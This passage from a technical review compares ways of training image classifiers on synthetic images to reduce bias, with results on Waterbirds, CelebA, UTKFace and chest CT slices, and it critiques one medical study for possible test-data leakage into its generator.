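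When 99.9% of the training images are aligned, the order reverses. Group DRO can only reweight existing images, and in a training set the size of Waterbirds, 0.1% is about five images. Group DRO scored below even ERM on all three datasets. A stronger L2 penalty or earlier stopping might have helped, but it's hard to see how reweighting five images could close a gap of 60 points. This result, from a setting with almost no real exceptions, is the clearest evidence in favour of synthetic ones.

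Prompts alone did poorly on the ordinary Waterbirds partly because the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, has the same bias as the dataset. More than half of its pictures of waterbirds on land contained water, even when the prompt excluded it. Newer models may follow such a prompt better. Fine-tuning didn't always help. On the severe version of UTKFace, all the fine-tuned generators scored below prompts alone, and the pictures of girls included boys, grey images and others that looked nothing like the dataset.

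### Training on real and synthetic images together

Basu and colleagues train on synthetic and real images in separate stages, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.1% on CelebA. Training on the real images and the balanced synthetic images from Clustered DreamBooth together gave 48.3%, hardly better than ERM, and balancing the groups in the combined set gave 46.7%. The difference between separate and combined training was smaller on Waterbirds and almost zero on UTKFace.

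The 46.7% is striking because gender no longer predicts hair colour in a balanced set, so a network should have no reason to use it. Basu and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between real and synthetic images. A more specific explanation is that the network can tell the two apart. Real blond men are rare, so most of the blond men in a balanced set are synthetic. A network that recognises synthetic images can treat them separately and still use gender to predict hair colour in real ones.

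BiasEdit might have the same problem, since it trains on originals and edits together. In its BFFHQ training set without real exceptions, every original fits the correlation and every successful edit breaks it. A network that detected traces of the editor could therefore classify every training image correctly by predicting the class correlated with gender for originals and the other class for edits. Since all test images are originals, it would then classify them all by gender. The classifier clearly did not follow this rule completely, but partial reliance on it could be one reason why conflict accuracy stopped at 62% while aligned accuracy stayed at 99%. One could test this by passing the originals through the editor too, with an instruction that changes nothing important, so that every training image had the same traces. Seo and colleagues do not report such a control.

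Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) provide another comparison of the two schedules in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, where they trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in slices from chest CT scans. The main problem in their data is that some combinations of age and sex are rare. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate slices for a given age, sex and diagnosis, and made 2,000 for each of 20 combinations.

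They score classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing:

| Training | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| Class-balanced subset of the real slices | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| 40,000 synthetic and 40,000 real slices together | 0.852 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 synthetic and 500 real slices together | 0.696 | 0.157 |
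| 40,000 synthetic slices first, then 585 real ones | 0.805 | 0.524 |

The last two rows use nearly the same images, yet training in sequence rather than on a mixed set more than tripled the worst group's score. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.83 as the mean for the last row.) Ibrahim and colleagues explain that synthetic slices outnumber real ones by 80 to 1 in the mixed set, so the real ones can't correct the generator's errors. The second stage of sequential training uses only real slices.

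They also claim that the method beats training on all the real data while using only 1% of it. This claim is much weaker than it sounds, because the generator was trained on 62,829 real slices, more than the full training set contains. Those slices come from the hold-out partition, which also supplies the real test images, so the synthetic slices may contain information about the test patients that the classifiers trained only on real data never had. This affects the comparison between the two schedules less, because both used the same synthetic slices.

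The synthetic slices may also be less balanced than intended. A separate classifier recovered the intended sex for about 85% of synthetic slices made with the same generator, but the intended age group for only about 33%, where guessing among five groups would give 20%. Either age is hard to see in a CT slice or the requested age has little effect on the generator's output. The class-balanced subset balances only the two diagnoses, while the synthetic set is meant to balance age and sex as well. Ibrahim and colleagues did not include the natural comparison, which would have been real slices resampled by age, sex and diagnosis.
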